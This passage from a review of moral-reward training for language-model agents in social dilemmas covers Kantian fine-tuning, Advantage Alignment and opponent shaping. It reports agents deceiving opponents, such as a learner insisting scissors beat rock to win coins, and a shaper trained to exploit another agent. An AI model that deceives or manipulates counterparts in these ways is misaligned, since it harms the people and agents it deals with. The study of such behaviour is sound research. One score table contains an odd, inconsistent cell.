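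Researchers could separate some of these explanations by changing only the number of players. In a two-player version, each player has 4 tokens, must contribute all or none, and gets a return of 0.75. Each earns 6 if both contribute and 4 if neither does, while a lone contributor earns 3 and the free rider 7. Every payoff is exactly 3 more than in the prisoner's dilemma used by Tennant and colleagues, so this is the same dilemma in the format of a public goods game. A four-player version with a return of 0.5 keeps the threshold at 1/3. If only the four-player version reduced harmful actions, group size would be the likely cause.

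The need to match a game's complexity to a model's ability is easier to explain, although the explanation is also a guess. If a weak model failed every attempt at a complicated game, or a strong model already played a simple one perfectly, its replies would all score alike and it would have little to learn from.

Other evidence on two-player games is mixed. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (Singh, 2026) found that moral training on the prisoner's dilemma lowered a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model's accuracy on ETHICS, a set of moral judgment questions, from 78% to 66.5%. The same training slightly improved the model's choices in short stories and had mixed effects on two smaller models. A model's moral judgments and moral choices can therefore move in opposite directions, so testing one is a poor substitute for testing the other.

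Skill also carries over partly from group games. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, trained Qwen3 models on three games in which players talk to teammates and try to work out each other's hidden roles. They combined example answers with reinforcement learning, using the result of the game as the reward. Against a much stronger Gemma model, the four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model raised its win rate from 33% to 81% in these games and from 39% to 54% in three new ones, a gain about a third as large. Prompting alone added only about 6 points. These results don't show moral improvement, since someone who is good at reading and persuading other players can use the same skill to deceive them.

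### Training on written dilemmas

A more direct approach is to train on moral decisions that are already in text. *MoralReason* takes this approach with Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters. It uses 680 dilemmas from the existing MoralChoice dataset, selected because human annotators had disagreed on them. Each dilemma offers two actions. For example, a soldier can kill or spare a wounded enemy who will soon be able to fight again.

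The experimenters had Claude Sonnet 4, a model from Anthropic, reason through every dilemma from utilitarian, deontological and virtue-ethics perspectives and choose an action under each perspective. These choices became the labels. In the dilemma about the wounded enemy, Claude chose to kill him under the utilitarian perspective and to spare him under the other two. Claude's choices differed between perspectives on 171 dilemmas, and the experimenters used 119 of these for training and 50 for testing.

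They first taught the model to write out its reasoning by having it imitate examples from all three perspectives. They then trained a separate copy for each perspective with GRPO, sampling four replies at a time. The reward had two parts:

| Part of the reply | Reward |
|---|---|
| **Decision matches the label** | +3 |
| **Decision does not match the label** | −1 |
| **No clear decision** | −3 |
| **Each keyword associated with the perspective** | +0.3, up to a total of +2 |

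A reply with the right decision and no keywords scores 3, while one with the wrong decision and many keywords scores 1. The experimenters set the limit on keywords so that fluent moral language could not make up for a wrong decision. But when all four replies make the same decision, their scores differ only by keywords, so the update trains the model's vocabulary instead of its choices.

This reward is less transparent than a payoff formula. Anyone can check that a matching decision earns 3 points, but the formula does not define what makes an action utilitarian. Claude labeled the actions case by case, and in this respect the method resembles Constitutional AI. Human annotators helped select the original dilemmas but did not assign these labels, so the experiment measures agreement with Claude's understanding of each theory.

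### What the alignment scores mean

To score a model, the experimenters first calculated *s*, the share of the actions labeled with a given perspective that the model chose. They then converted the three shares into scores that add up to 1:

score = exp(*s*/τ) / [exp(*s*<sub>util</sub>/τ) + exp(*s*<sub>deont</sub>/τ) + exp(*s*<sub>virtue</sub>/τ)]

The *s* in the numerator is the share for the perspective being scored. The temperature τ is a positive number, and lowering it magnifies the differences between the shares. If a model matches 70% of the utilitarian labels and 50% of the labels for each other perspective, its utilitarian score is 0.79 when τ is 0.1 and 0.58 when τ is 0.2. The scores therefore show which perspective a model's choices fit best but don't measure how many decisions it got right.

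| Model | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Virtue score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before reinforcement learning** | 0.207 | 0.207 | 0.586 |
| **Trained on utilitarian labels** | 0.964 | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| **Trained on deontological labels** | 0.657 minus 0.392, or 0.265 | 0.657 | 0.079 |

| **Trained on virtue labels** | 0.207 | 0.207 | 0.586 |

On unseen dilemmas, the utilitarian score rose by 0.757 and the deontological score by 0.450. These gains are based on each model's best score at any point in training, measured on the test dilemmas, so they are somewhat inflated. This matters little for the utilitarian model, which peaked at the last of 150 steps, but the deontological model peaked at step 75 and then got worse.

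Virtue training never improved on the starting score, so the last row of the table shows the untrained model. The experimenters suggest that the model already leaned toward virtue ethics and had little left to learn. That could explain a small gain, but not why the virtue score fell during training, and a starting score of 0.586 left plenty of room to improve. If the model's four replies often agreed, the keyword reward may have dominated its training, though the experimenters did not test this.

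A habit of picking the second action could also explain much of the utilitarian result. According to the published label counts, the first action is the deontological choice in 74.7% of dilemmas and the utilitarian choice in 58.5%. This 16-point gap can come only from dilemmas where the two perspectives disagree. If the counts are typical of the whole dataset, the second action must be the utilitarian choice in at least 64% of the 171 dilemmas used in the experiment and the deontological choice in at most 36%, so a model that always picked it would look strongly utilitarian.

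In the published examples, the second action is also the more drastic one, such as killing the enemy soldier or helping a dying parent to commit suicide. A model could therefore have learned to prefer drastic acts without weighing their consequences. The paper doesn't report shuffling the two actions, which would rule out a habit based on position, or adding dilemmas where the drastic act does more harm, which would rule out a habit of choosing drastic acts.

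The deontological result is harder to attribute to a preference for the first action. A model that always picked the first action would score higher on virtue than on utilitarianism, because the virtue labels also favor the first action. The trained model scored higher on utilitarianism than on virtue, so it must have learned something more specific.

### Training on a Kantian utility function

Lu and colleagues took the opposite route and trained on games alone. They used example answers that worked through this utility function:

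*u*(*x*) = (1 − κ) · *A*(*x*) + κ · *B*(*x*)

Here *x* is the agent's strategy. *A* is the number of points the agent expects to earn given its beliefs about how the opponent will play, and *B* is the number it would earn if the opponent also followed *x*. The second term is a simple form of Kant's test. The weight κ was 0 for the self-interested model and 0.5 for the Kantian one.

In the prisoner's dilemma of Tennant and colleagues, cooperating lowers *A* by 1 point and raises *B* by 2, from 1 to 3, so cooperating is better whenever κ is above 1/3. The threshold is the same for a weight on the opponent's points, but the two rules are not equivalent, because the Kantian formula counts only the agent's own points.

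Each model learned from 400 sequential prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs. To determine the answers, Lu and colleagues assumed that opponents cooperate as often as people did in an earlier experiment. In 80% of the examples, they kept only payoffs for which the intended type of agent would act differently from other types, such as altruists. This useful precaution makes a general habit of cooperating less successful.

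The training only partly worked. Lu and colleagues estimated κ from the models' later choices in three kinds of game and got 0.41 for the Kantian model, close to its target of 0.5. The estimate for the self-interested model was 0.17, further from its target of 0 than the 0.05 for untrained GPT-4o. The self-interested model also cooperated every time it moved first in the prisoner's dilemma, even though its stated beliefs made defection the better choice.

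Prompting had less effect than training. When Lu and colleagues only described GPT-4o as self-interested or Kantian in its instructions, it cooperated often under both descriptions and did not respond consistently to payoffs.

### Self-driving cars

Lu and colleagues then gave the models questions from earlier surveys about self-driving cars. In one, a car must either swerve and kill its passenger or stay on course and kill ten pedestrians. GPT-4o without fine-tuning and both fine-tuned models called swerving the moral choice in all 200 sessions, compared with 74 to 79% of human participants. Because all three models gave the same answer, this question doesn't show what the fine-tuning changed.

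Another survey put the respondent in the car with a family member or a coworker, and 20 pedestrians in its path. It asked how likely the respondent would be to buy a car that saves the most lives, and how likely to buy one that always protects its passengers. These are the average answers on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Type of car and passenger | GPT-4o | Self-interested model | Kantian model | People |
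|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Saves the most lives, family member** | 65.8 | 20.0 | 65.9 | 27 |
| **Saves the most lives, coworker** | 71.4 | 87.5 | 67.0 | 36.5 |
| **Protects passengers, family member** | 13.8 | 0.0 | 7.4 | 46.4 |
| **Protects passengers, coworker** | 21.4 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 41.3 |

The Kantian model treated family and coworkers alike, as Lu and colleagues emphasize. But its answers about the life-saving car were very close to those of GPT-4o before fine-tuning, so the Kantian examples had little effect on these answers.

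The self-interested model changed much more, but not as its utility function predicts. The respondent is a passenger in both versions and dies if the car swerves, so a purely selfish buyer should want the car that protects passengers and should not care whether the other passenger is a relative. The model gave that car a score of 0 or close to it. The average of 20 had a standard deviation of 40, as it would if the model answered 100 in a fifth of the sessions and 0 in the rest, so it looks more like an unstable answer than a moderate preference.

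### Setting prices

In the other application, two models acted as competing firms and set prices for 300 rounds. Each unit cost 1 to produce, and customers bought more from the cheaper firm. In a single round, two selfish firms would each charge 1.47, the competitive price, while a monopolist controlling both would charge 1.93. One version of the prompt emphasized long-run profit, and the other encouraged exploration and stated that undercutting a rival increases sales. Each pairing played three times under each prompt. The table gives average prices over the last 20 rounds when both firms used the same model.

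| Model | Prompt emphasizing long-run profit | Prompt encouraging competition |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 1.84 | 1.53 |
| **Self-interested** | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| **Kantian** | 1.64 | 1.44 |

The Kantian model charged the least under both prompts, and its price changed the least between them. Lu and colleagues suggest that preference-aligned agents could reduce the risk of tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices high without an explicit agreement.

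But the Kantian formula leads to higher prices. If both firms always charge the same amount, each earns the most at the monopoly price, so the second term of the formula pushes prices up. With κ at 0.5, and each firm expecting the other to match it, the formula gives an equilibrium price of about 1.71. The formula does not include customers' losses. Lu and colleagues describe pricing below the competitive level as consistent with Kantian preferences, but such pricing conflicts with the utility function used to generate the training answers.

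Training clearly changed how the models set prices, but they may not have been applying the intended function. GPT-4o may have connected the Kantian examples with a broader idea of fairness that includes customers, though this is only a guess. If so, moral behavior did spread beyond the training games, but the function describes that behavior poorly.

Chen, Hansen and Lu, in *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, also report changes on safety tests. Kantian training raised GPT-4o's score for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, from 0.22 to 0.84. Accuracy on one part of a test for social bias rose from 0.72 to 0.97, while the rate of invented facts did not change. These are large effects for 400 examples about payoffs. They may come from practice in step-by-step reasoning instead of from Kantian values. The self-interested model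 had the same practice, so it would be a good control. Chen and colleagues write that "much work still remains" in establishing how well such training carries over.

### How far the tests are from the training

These experiments differ greatly in how much changed between training and testing.

| Experiment | Training | Test | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tennant and colleagues** | One prisoner's dilemma | Other matrix games and reworded prompts | Two players, two actions and, in most tests, a similar prompt |
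| ***MoralReason*** | 119 written dilemmas | 50 other dilemmas | The dataset, the two-action format and the source of the labels |
| **Lu and colleagues** | 400 sequential prisoner's dilemmas | Car surveys and price setting | Numerical outcomes, in the pricing task |
| ***Pedagogical Games*** | Numerical public goods games | Interactive environments on unrelated subjects | Repeated interaction |

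*MoralReason* objects that Tennant and colleagues tested their agents on games too similar to the training games, but the same objection applies to its own tests. A new story about assisted suicide or war is a bigger change than a new payoff table, but the test and training dilemmas came from the same dataset, and Claude labeled both. A model that had learned Claude's tendencies, or a preference for drastic acts, would do well on all of them.

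When a test is further from the training task, a simple habit is less likely to succeed, but it is also harder to establish what the trained rule requires. In a matrix game, a program can calculate the best move under any of the reward functions. For the written dilemmas, another language model had to judge which choice was best. In the pricing task, the best choice could be calculated from the formula, but the behavior that looked most moral departed from it. A count of harmful actions is useful to anyone deploying an agent, but it cannot show that the agent is following a particular moral rule.

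Researchers could combine the strengths of both kinds of test by writing interactive stories with known consequences for everyone involved. In some stories, the action that sounds harmful would produce the best total outcome, so a utilitarian agent and one that merely avoids unpleasant words would choose differently. The experiment would also need a model trained on the same games with the selfish reward. If that model took fewer harmful actions too, the improvement would have come from practice at the games rather than the moral reward.

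## Cooperation with opponents who exploit it

An agent's exploitability is how much a selfish opponent can gain at its expense. Counting the agent's harmful actions doesn't measure this, because an agent can treat everyone well and still lose heavily to such an opponent. Language models trained to maximize the total payoff cooperate almost perfectly with each other, but selfishly trained models exploit them. An alternative method, Advantage Alignment, adds no moral term to the reward. It produces agents that usually cooperate and also retaliate, although the training sometimes fails.

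### The cost of never retaliating

In the prisoner's dilemma that Tennant and colleagues used, an agent that always cooperates earns 0 points a round against an opponent that always defects, and the opponent earns 4. Tit-for-tat cooperates with this opponent only in the first round and then defects, so both players earn 1 point in each later round. After ten rounds, the unconditional cooperator has 0 points to its opponent's 40, while tit-for-tat has 9 to its opponent's 13.

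The difference matters even more when the opponent is learning. Against an unconditional cooperator, a selfish learner earns 4 points a round by defecting and 3 by cooperating, which gives it a reason to keep defecting that tit-for-tat removes. Under Lerer and Peysakhovich's definition of a social dilemma, if one player commits to cooperating, its partner can earn more at that player's expense.

Moral rewards differ in whether they permit retaliation. The table shows how defecting against a defector affects the reward for that round, and what an agent following the best single-round policy would earn against a constant defector after the first round.

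| Reward | Effect of retaliating | Agent's points | Opponent's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Utilitarian** | Lowers the reward | 0 | 4 |
| **Kindness** | Lowers the reward | 0 | 4 |
| **Deontological** | None | 0 to 1 | 1 to 4 |
| **Combined** | Raises the reward | 1 | 1 |
| **Equality** | Raises the reward | 1 | 1 |

The deontological reward permits retaliation, so an agent trained on it may or may not be exploitable. Selfish agents exploited the agents trained on this reward in 2023, but the Gemma agents mostly retaliated in the tests with new labels.

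A utilitarian agent could still have a reason to retaliate if its training counted later rounds. Retaliating against a defector lowers the total from 4 points to 2 in that round. If retaliation led both players to cooperate from then on, the total would be 6 instead of 4 in every later round. This gain outweighs the loss when the discount factor is above 1/2. The agent has no such reason to retaliate against an opponent that will defect whatever happens.

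### Trust-and-Split

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested agents trained on the sum of both players' rewards against selfish agents. They designed a bargaining game called Trust-and-Split, in which two agents divide ten coins in each of ten rounds.

At the start of a round, each agent receives a hand of rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 points to the agent with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Neither agent knows the other's hand, so each sends the other one message, which may be false. Both then say at the same time how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, each gets a share in proportion to its request. The game reveals the hands and requests before the next round, so an agent can respond to a lie or a greedy request.

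The pair earns the most if both tell the truth and the agent with the winning hand takes everything. That agent gets 100 points and the other gets 0. Each has the winning hand half the time, so both average 50. If both always ask for all ten coins, they get five each, worth 50 points to the agent with the winning hand and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5. An agent with the losing hand therefore gains 5 points by asking for everything instead of yielding, while the other loses 50. It would prefer to yield if it gave the other's points any weight above 1/10, so the full utilitarian weight is far more than enough.

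Piche and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with seven billion parameters, using eight random seeds for each method. The selfish agents maximized their own points, while the cooperators maximized the players' combined points. In training, Piche and colleagues also counted points from later rounds, which Tennant and colleagues appear not to have done. The table gives average points per round, including those for Advantage Alignment.

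| First agent | Second agent | First agent's points | Second agent's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Selfish** | Selfish | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| **Sum of rewards** | Sum of rewards | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| **Sum of rewards** | Selfish | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| **Advantage Alignment** | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| **Advantage Alignment** | Selfish | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| **Advantage Alignment** | Sum of rewards | 44.9 | 37.1 |

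Agents trained on the sum of rewards scored within 0.1 points of the maximum when paired with each other. Against selfish agents, their score fell by almost two thirds, to 10 points less than they would have scored by being equally greedy. The selfish agents scored 50.6, only slightly more than the 49.9 from mutual cooperation.

The cooperators earned even less than they would have by always yielding with the losing hand and asking for all ten coins with the winning hand. An agent with that policy would average 25 points against a greedy opponent, which would average 52.5. The cooperators' opponents also earned less than 52.5. The two sides may have misunderstood each other, since each had trained only with copies of itself.

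Training with copies also limits what the experiment shows about the utilitarian reward. Once the cooperators had learned to share, they stopped meeting greedy partners, so they had little chance to discover that retaliation might get a greedy partner to cooperate again. A utilitarian agent trained against opponents that respond to punishment might behave differently.

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, had found the same weakness outside language models, in small neural networks playing a similar bargaining game. Agents trained on shared rewards did well with one another but did not learn to retaliate when selfish agents exploited them.

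### How Advantage Alignment works

Advantage Alignment is a form of opponent shaping, in which an agent accounts for how its actions influence an opponent's behavior or learning. The agent still aims to maximize its own points. LOLA, an early opponent-shaping method, simulated the opponent's next learning step. Piche and colleagues considered LOLA impractical for language models because the computation it requires grows with the square of the number of parameters.

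Duque and colleagues assume that the opponent is learning to maximize its own return and that it chooses an action more often when that action's expected return is higher. When the opponent does something that benefits the agent, the agent can make that action more rewarding by treating the opponent well in later rounds, which encourages the opponent to repeat it. Treating the opponent badly after an action that hurts the agent makes that action less rewarding.

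The method puts this reasoning into the update. In round *t*, the agent's action receives a credit of

*C*<sub>t</sub> = *A*<sub>t</sub> + β · γ · *B*<sub>t</sub> · *P*<sub>t</sub>

where

*P*<sub>t</sub> = γ*A*<sub>t−1</sub> + γ²*A*<sub>t−2</sub> + …

Training makes actions with a positive credit more likely and those with a negative credit less likely. *A*<sub>t</sub>, the ordinary selfish part of the update, is the agent's own advantage, calculated much as in GRPO but also counting points from later rounds. *B*<sub>t</sub> is the opponent's advantage in the same round, and is positive when the round went well for the opponent.

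*P*<sub>t</sub> adds up the agent's own advantages from earlier rounds, so it shows whether the interaction has gone well for the agent so far. The discount factor γ gives less weight to older rounds. The strength β determines how much the opponent's advantage matters, and setting it to 0 restores selfish training. For more than two players, *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) uses the same formula but sums the extra term over all the other players.

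The effect of the extra term depends on the signs of *B*<sub>t</sub> and *P*<sub>t</sub>:

| How earlier rounds went for the agent | Action that helps the opponent | Action that hurts the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| **Better than average** | More likely | Less likely |
| **Worse than average** | Less likely | More likely |

For example, suppose cooperating has an advantage of −1 for the agent and +3 for the opponent. With the settings Piche and colleagues used for the prisoner's dilemma, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the credit for cooperating is −1 + 1.35*P*<sub>t</sub>. If *P*<sub>t</sub> is 2, the credit is 1.7 and training encourages cooperation. If *P*<sub>t</sub> is −2, the credit is −3.7 and training discourages it. Unlike under the utilitarian reward, how much the opponent's points count, and whether they count for or against an action, depends on what happened before.

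If the strength β is too low, agents become greedy, as they do under selfish training. Piche and colleagues found that if it is too high, agents can increase the extra term by making their own advantages negative, since the product of two negative numbers is positive.

Duque and colleagues also prove that the extra term is zero when both agents are already playing a Nash equilibrium, so the method doesn't disturb stable cooperation, but it also cannot move two agents out of settled mutual defection. To keep the agents from settling there, Piche and colleagues had each agent play about half its games against earlier versions of itself.

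### What the trained agents did

In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents trained with Advantage Alignment learned a policy close to tit-for-tat. They cooperated with themselves and with unconditional cooperators, and lost little to constant defectors after the first round. Defecting against a cooperator earned 5 points in this version of the game, compared with 4 in the experiments with Gemma, so the temptation to defect was larger.

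In Trust-and-Split, they averaged 41.6 points with each other and 26.2 against selfish agents, which earned 30.0. A selfish agent could therefore gain little by exploiting them. But they cooperated less with each other than the agents trained on the sum of rewards did, and they earned more than those agents when the two kinds played each other.

These averages include two failed training runs out of eight, in which the agents became greedy. If those two seeds scored the same as the selfish agents, the other six averaged about 46 points when playing themselves. Under the same assumption, those six averaged about 43 points against the cooperators, who averaged about 44. The apparent exploitation of cooperators in this game could then come almost entirely from the two failed seeds.

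That explanation doesn't cover a simpler game, Split No-Comm, in which the agents divide three kinds of items, know each other's values and cannot send messages. Advantage Alignment agents earned 134 points a round against unconditional cooperators, who earned 102.7. Removing two greedy seeds by the same method still leaves a gap of about 17 points. When playing each other, the Advantage Alignment agents earned 109.8, or about 86% of the maximum. Against defectors, they earned 82.0 and the defectors earned 86.5.

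As a harder test, Piche and colleagues then trained a new selfish agent against a fixed one. In Trust-and-Split, the learner began to profit after about 50 training steps against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI. The learner sometimes insisted that scissors beat rock, and the larger model, set to low reasoning effort, accepted this and gave up the coins. A single run against GPT-5 nano had a similar result. When the fixed opponent was an Advantage Alignment agent, the learner couldn't find a way to exploit it and learned to cooperate.

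This is the experiment's best evidence for the method, because a learner can search for weaknesses that a constant defector would miss. But a different learner or a longer search might still find a weakness.

A prompt describing tit-for-tat was enough to produce similar behavior in the prisoner's dilemma, but not robust cooperation in the two bargaining games. When Piche and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo3, another seven-billion-parameter model, with their Trust-and-Split settings, all three runs broke down after about 400 steps and produced malformed text. They had not adjusted the settings for that model, so the failure may be correctable, but the successful results come from one family of models.

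The original results with small networks extend to larger groups. In a game where seven agents harvest apples that stop growing back if the group takes too many, Duque and colleagues put five copies of each trained agent with two exploiters. On a scale where a random agent scores 0, their best Advantage Alignment agent scored 1.63 and no other method averaged more than 0.94. They chose that agent from ten seeds, so its score is better evidence of what the method can achieve than of what a typical run would produce.

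### Valuing others or making cooperation pay

Under a utilitarian reward, the other player's points matter in themselves, while under opponent shaping they matter only because that player's behavior affects the agent's own future points. Both approaches can lead to cooperation between similar agents, but they prescribe different actions when the agent gets nothing in return for cooperating.

Moral rewards have a clear advantage when the affected person cannot reciprocate or retaliate, as with a stranger the agent will never meet again or a bystander with no move in the game. In a single-round game, there are no earlier advantages to multiply, so Advantage Alignment reduces to selfish training, while the utilitarian reward still favors cooperation. The utilitarian reward also worked better among agents with the same training, averaging 49.9 points with almost no variation between seeds. A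 company that controls every agent in a system may care more about that reliability than about exploitation by outsiders.

Supporters of unconditional cooperation can also argue that a cooperative agent may persuade its teammates to cooperate. In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on cooperative arguments, after removing examples that justified retaliation. The model then joined four copies that had not been fine-tuned, on a team that voted on each move in a repeated prisoner's dilemma against another team. Including the fine-tuned model raised the team's cooperation rate from 24.8% to 62.2%. The rate was 38% when the model could state its vote but not argue for it.

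This shows that a committed cooperator can influence others without punishing them. But the trained agent was persuading teammates who shared its payoff, which is easier than persuading an opponent that profits from exploiting it. When Hsing and colleagues used the same technique to train an agent to argue for defection and added it to a team of Llama models, the team's cooperation fell from 62% to 13%.

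The argument for opponent shaping is strongest when the agents have different owners. A developer can choose the reward for its own agent but not for rival agents. If its agent never retaliates, a rival gains by being selfish and may then exploit other agents too. An agent that retaliates can make cooperation the more profitable choice even for an opponent with no moral training. Its owner also has a selfish reason to use it, which eases Willis and colleagues' concern that independent parties won't adopt rewards that leave them worse off.

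Retaliation can lower total welfare. When selfish agents exploited the cooperators in Trust-and-Split, the pair earned a total of 68.1 points a round. When they met Advantage Alignment agents, the pair earned only 56.2, because each side asked for coins that were worth more to the other. If the selfish agents were never going to change, a utilitarian should prefer the first outcome. But two Advantage Alignment agents earned a total of 83.2, and a selfish learner learned to cooperate with a fixed Advantage Alignment agent. The utilitarian case for retaliation therefore depends on how many opponents will respond to it by cooperating.

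Like the utilitarian reward, Advantage Alignment needs the opponent's payoffs during training, because it uses them to calculate the opponent's advantage. An agent trained with either method can then play without them.

Cooperation may also be possible without either method. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) reports that a population of selfish learners can come to cooperate if its members learn at different speeds. These learners used simple strategies for the iterated prisoner's dilemma and didn't anticipate how others would learn. A test between two agents may therefore not predict behavior in a mixed population, but the result doesn't show that language models would do the same.

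### Shaping an opponent to exploit it

An agent's influence on its opponent can make cooperation worthwhile, but it can also make the opponent easier to exploit. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) demonstrated this with the small Gemma 2 model that Tennant and colleagues had used. Their method, ShapeLLM, trains an agent called a shaper against a selfish learner. The learner updates after every 20-round game, while the shaper updates only after five games, so the shaper's training gives it credit for changing how the learner plays in later games.

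Two ordinary selfish learners ended up defecting against each other and earned 1 point each. When a shaper played a learner, the shaper earned 3.96 points and the learner earned 0.10, although the learner could have earned at least 1 by always defecting. The shaper cooperated often at first but quickly cut back. It then cooperated just often enough to keep the learner cooperating, before slowly cutting back again. The method worked whether the learner initially cooperated about 25, 50 or 75% of the time.

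The exploited agent in this experiment was selfish, so training an agent without moral rewards doesn't protect it from exploitation. An agent that keeps learning from its opponents can develop a harmful habit of cooperating even when its reward gives no weight to their interests.

In another version, Garcia Segura and colleagues increased the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation to about 6 points without changing its other payoffs. Every run then ended in mutual cooperation, with the learner earning 2.86 points. This is a moral reward of a kind, because it gives the shaper extra reward for the best joint outcome. Unlike the utilitarian reward, it still gives the shaper more for defecting against a defector (1 point) than for cooperating with one (0 points). The researchers also considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs, but that moved the equilibrium to one in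 which the shaper cooperates and its opponent defects.

Lerer and Peysakhovich combined concern for the total with retaliation in another way. They trained a cooperative policy on the sum of both players' rewards and a selfish policy on the agent's own reward. The agent starts with the cooperative policy and estimates how much its partner gains by departing from it. Once those gains pass a threshold, the agent uses the selfish policy for long enough that the partner loses more than it gained, then returns to cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the partner gains 1 point by defecting against a cooperator and loses 2 for each round of lost cooperation, so one round of punishment is enough.

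This rule is based on gains rather than a particular action, so it could apply to games where no move is labeled "defect". However, it requires two trained policies and a reliable estimate of the partner's payoffs. The combined reward of Tennant and colleagues is simpler and also favors retaliation, but Piche and colleagues compared Advantage Alignment only with the plain sum of rewards. Testing the combined reward in Trust-and-Split would show whether a moral rule can resist exploitation there without opponent shaping.

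## Whether cooperation survives later selfish training

Later selfish training means fine-tuning a morally trained agent again, this time to maximize its own payoff or to win. For example, a company might fine-tune a cooperative agent to earn more in negotiations. No published study appears to have trained a language-model agent on a moral reward in a social dilemma and then on a selfish reward. The closest evidence suggests that selfish training would eventually override the effects of moral training in the game used for training, but that some of those effects might last in situations the new reward doesn't cover.

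### How the incentive changes

After moral training, the moral reward may simply stop, a selfish reward may replace it, or both may apply together.

If all training stops, the agent's weights no longer change, so its policy stays the same. If the developer keeps training it on something unrelated, such as coding, the rewards neither encourage nor discourage defection, so any loss of cooperation would be a side effect.

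Once the game reward replaces the moral reward, each update depends only on the game reward, which has no term for what the agent learned earlier. In the prisoner's dilemma that Tennant and colleagues used, which is scored one round at a time, a morally trained agent then has the same 1-point incentive to defect as one that never had moral training.

Suppose training uses the utilitarian reward in a share *m* of the episodes and the game reward in the rest. The prompts are identical, so the agent cannot tell which reward is in use, and the average reward is *x* + *m* · *y*. Cooperation remains the best move as long as *m* is above one third, the usual threshold for this game. If the moral episodes use the deontological reward instead, cooperation is better after the opponent has cooperated as long as *m* is above one quarter, but defecting is still better after the opponent has defected.

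| Later reward | Advantage of cooperating after the opponent cooperated | Advantage of cooperating after the opponent defected |
|---|---|---|
| **Game reward only** | −1 | −1 |
| **Half game, half utilitarian** | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| **Half game, half deontological** | +1 | −0.5 |

This averaging works only if both rewards apply to the same kind of prompt. If the moral reward applied only to prompts that looked different, the agent could learn to cooperate on those prompts and defect on the rest.

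If training also counts rewards from later rounds, a selfish reward can favor cooperation with an opponent that retaliates. So when two copies of a morally trained agent continue training against each other, their earlier moral training affects what they learn from the selfish reward. Unlike copies trained on the utilitarian reward, copies trained on the combined reward have a reason not to defect, at least at first, because each still retaliates.

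### What could slow the change

The penalty for drifting from a reference model can slow the move to defection, and it can also change where the training ends. With a penalty of strength β, the policy that maximizes the penalized reward has these odds of cooperating:

odds = (reference model's odds) · exp(−1/β)

The 1 in the exponent is the point gained by defecting. The table shows the resulting cooperation rate for two possible reference models.

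| Penalty strength β | Reference cooperates 99% of the time | Reference cooperates 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 93% | 12% |
| **0.2** | 40% | 0.7% |
| **0.1** | 0.4% | Less than 0.01% |

A strong penalty on drift can therefore preserve cooperation indefinitely, but only if drift is measured from the morally trained agent. If it is measured from the original model, the penalty pulls the agent back toward how it behaved before moral training. Someone who wanted a selfish agent could also turn the penalty off.

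An agent that almost always cooperates is also slow to change, because it must sometimes defect to learn that defecting earns more reward. If it cooperates 99.99% of the time, it has about a 78% chance of never defecting in 2,500 moves (500 five-round episodes). For a simple learner with two actions, the expected update to its log-odds of cooperating is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is its probability of cooperating, so falling to 50% cooperation takes about 8 times as long from 99% as from 90%, and about 76 times as long from 99.9%. The optimizers used for language models rescale their updates, so the real ratios would differ.

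As its cooperation falls from 99% to 50%, the simple learner spends 88% of the time above 90% and then changes quickly. An experimenter who stopped early would see little response to the selfish reward and could easily mistake this slowness for robustness.

A learner that remembers its earlier training would change differently. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, model an agent that can either complete a task or follow a rule of conduct. In each situation, it counts how often its environment has rewarded each choice and chooses in about the same proportions. If it starts with no preference, and the environment rewards only following the rule on the first *n* occasions and only the task on the next *m*, its probability of choosing the task is then (1 + *m*)/(2 + *n* + *m*).

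After 500 occasions that rewarded good conduct, this agent needs another 500 that reward the task before it breaks the rule half the time. Doubling the moral training doubles the time needed to reverse it. But the change is gradual and starts early, with violations passing 10% after only 55 occasions.

Brennan and colleagues find that a finite memory weakens the protection, and their experiments with small neural networks suggest that retaining experience matters. Ordinary reinforcement fine-tuning keeps no such record of counts. Unless the developer mixes in old examples, each update uses only new replies, and the earlier training persists only to the extent that the weights retain it. The model's prediction of proportional protection may therefore be too optimistic for a language model.

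### Selfish training first, moral training second

Tennant and colleagues tested the opposite order, fine-tuning Gemma on the game reward for 500 episodes and then on the deontological or utilitarian reward for another 500. They called this "unlearning", meaning that the agent changes which principles it puts first, not that it loses knowledge.

The agents partly unlearned their selfish strategy, both against tit-for-tat and when two models trained together, but they cooperated less often than agents trained on a moral reward for all 1,000 episodes. In later tests with new labels, Tennant and colleagues describe their play as similar to that of the purely moral agents, though they also report that models trained on anything other than a purely moral reward had higher moral regret.

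This result shows that training with a moral reward can weaken a selfish habit, but it doesn't show that a moral habit can survive later training with a selfish reward. If anything, it gives reason to doubt this, because the later training changed much of what the model had learned earlier.

It is also unclear how much the selfish stage reduced the agents' cooperation, because the comparison agents had twice as much moral training. Tennant and colleagues attribute the lower cooperation to the shorter moral stage. A control with 500 moral episodes and no selfish stage would have separated the two effects.

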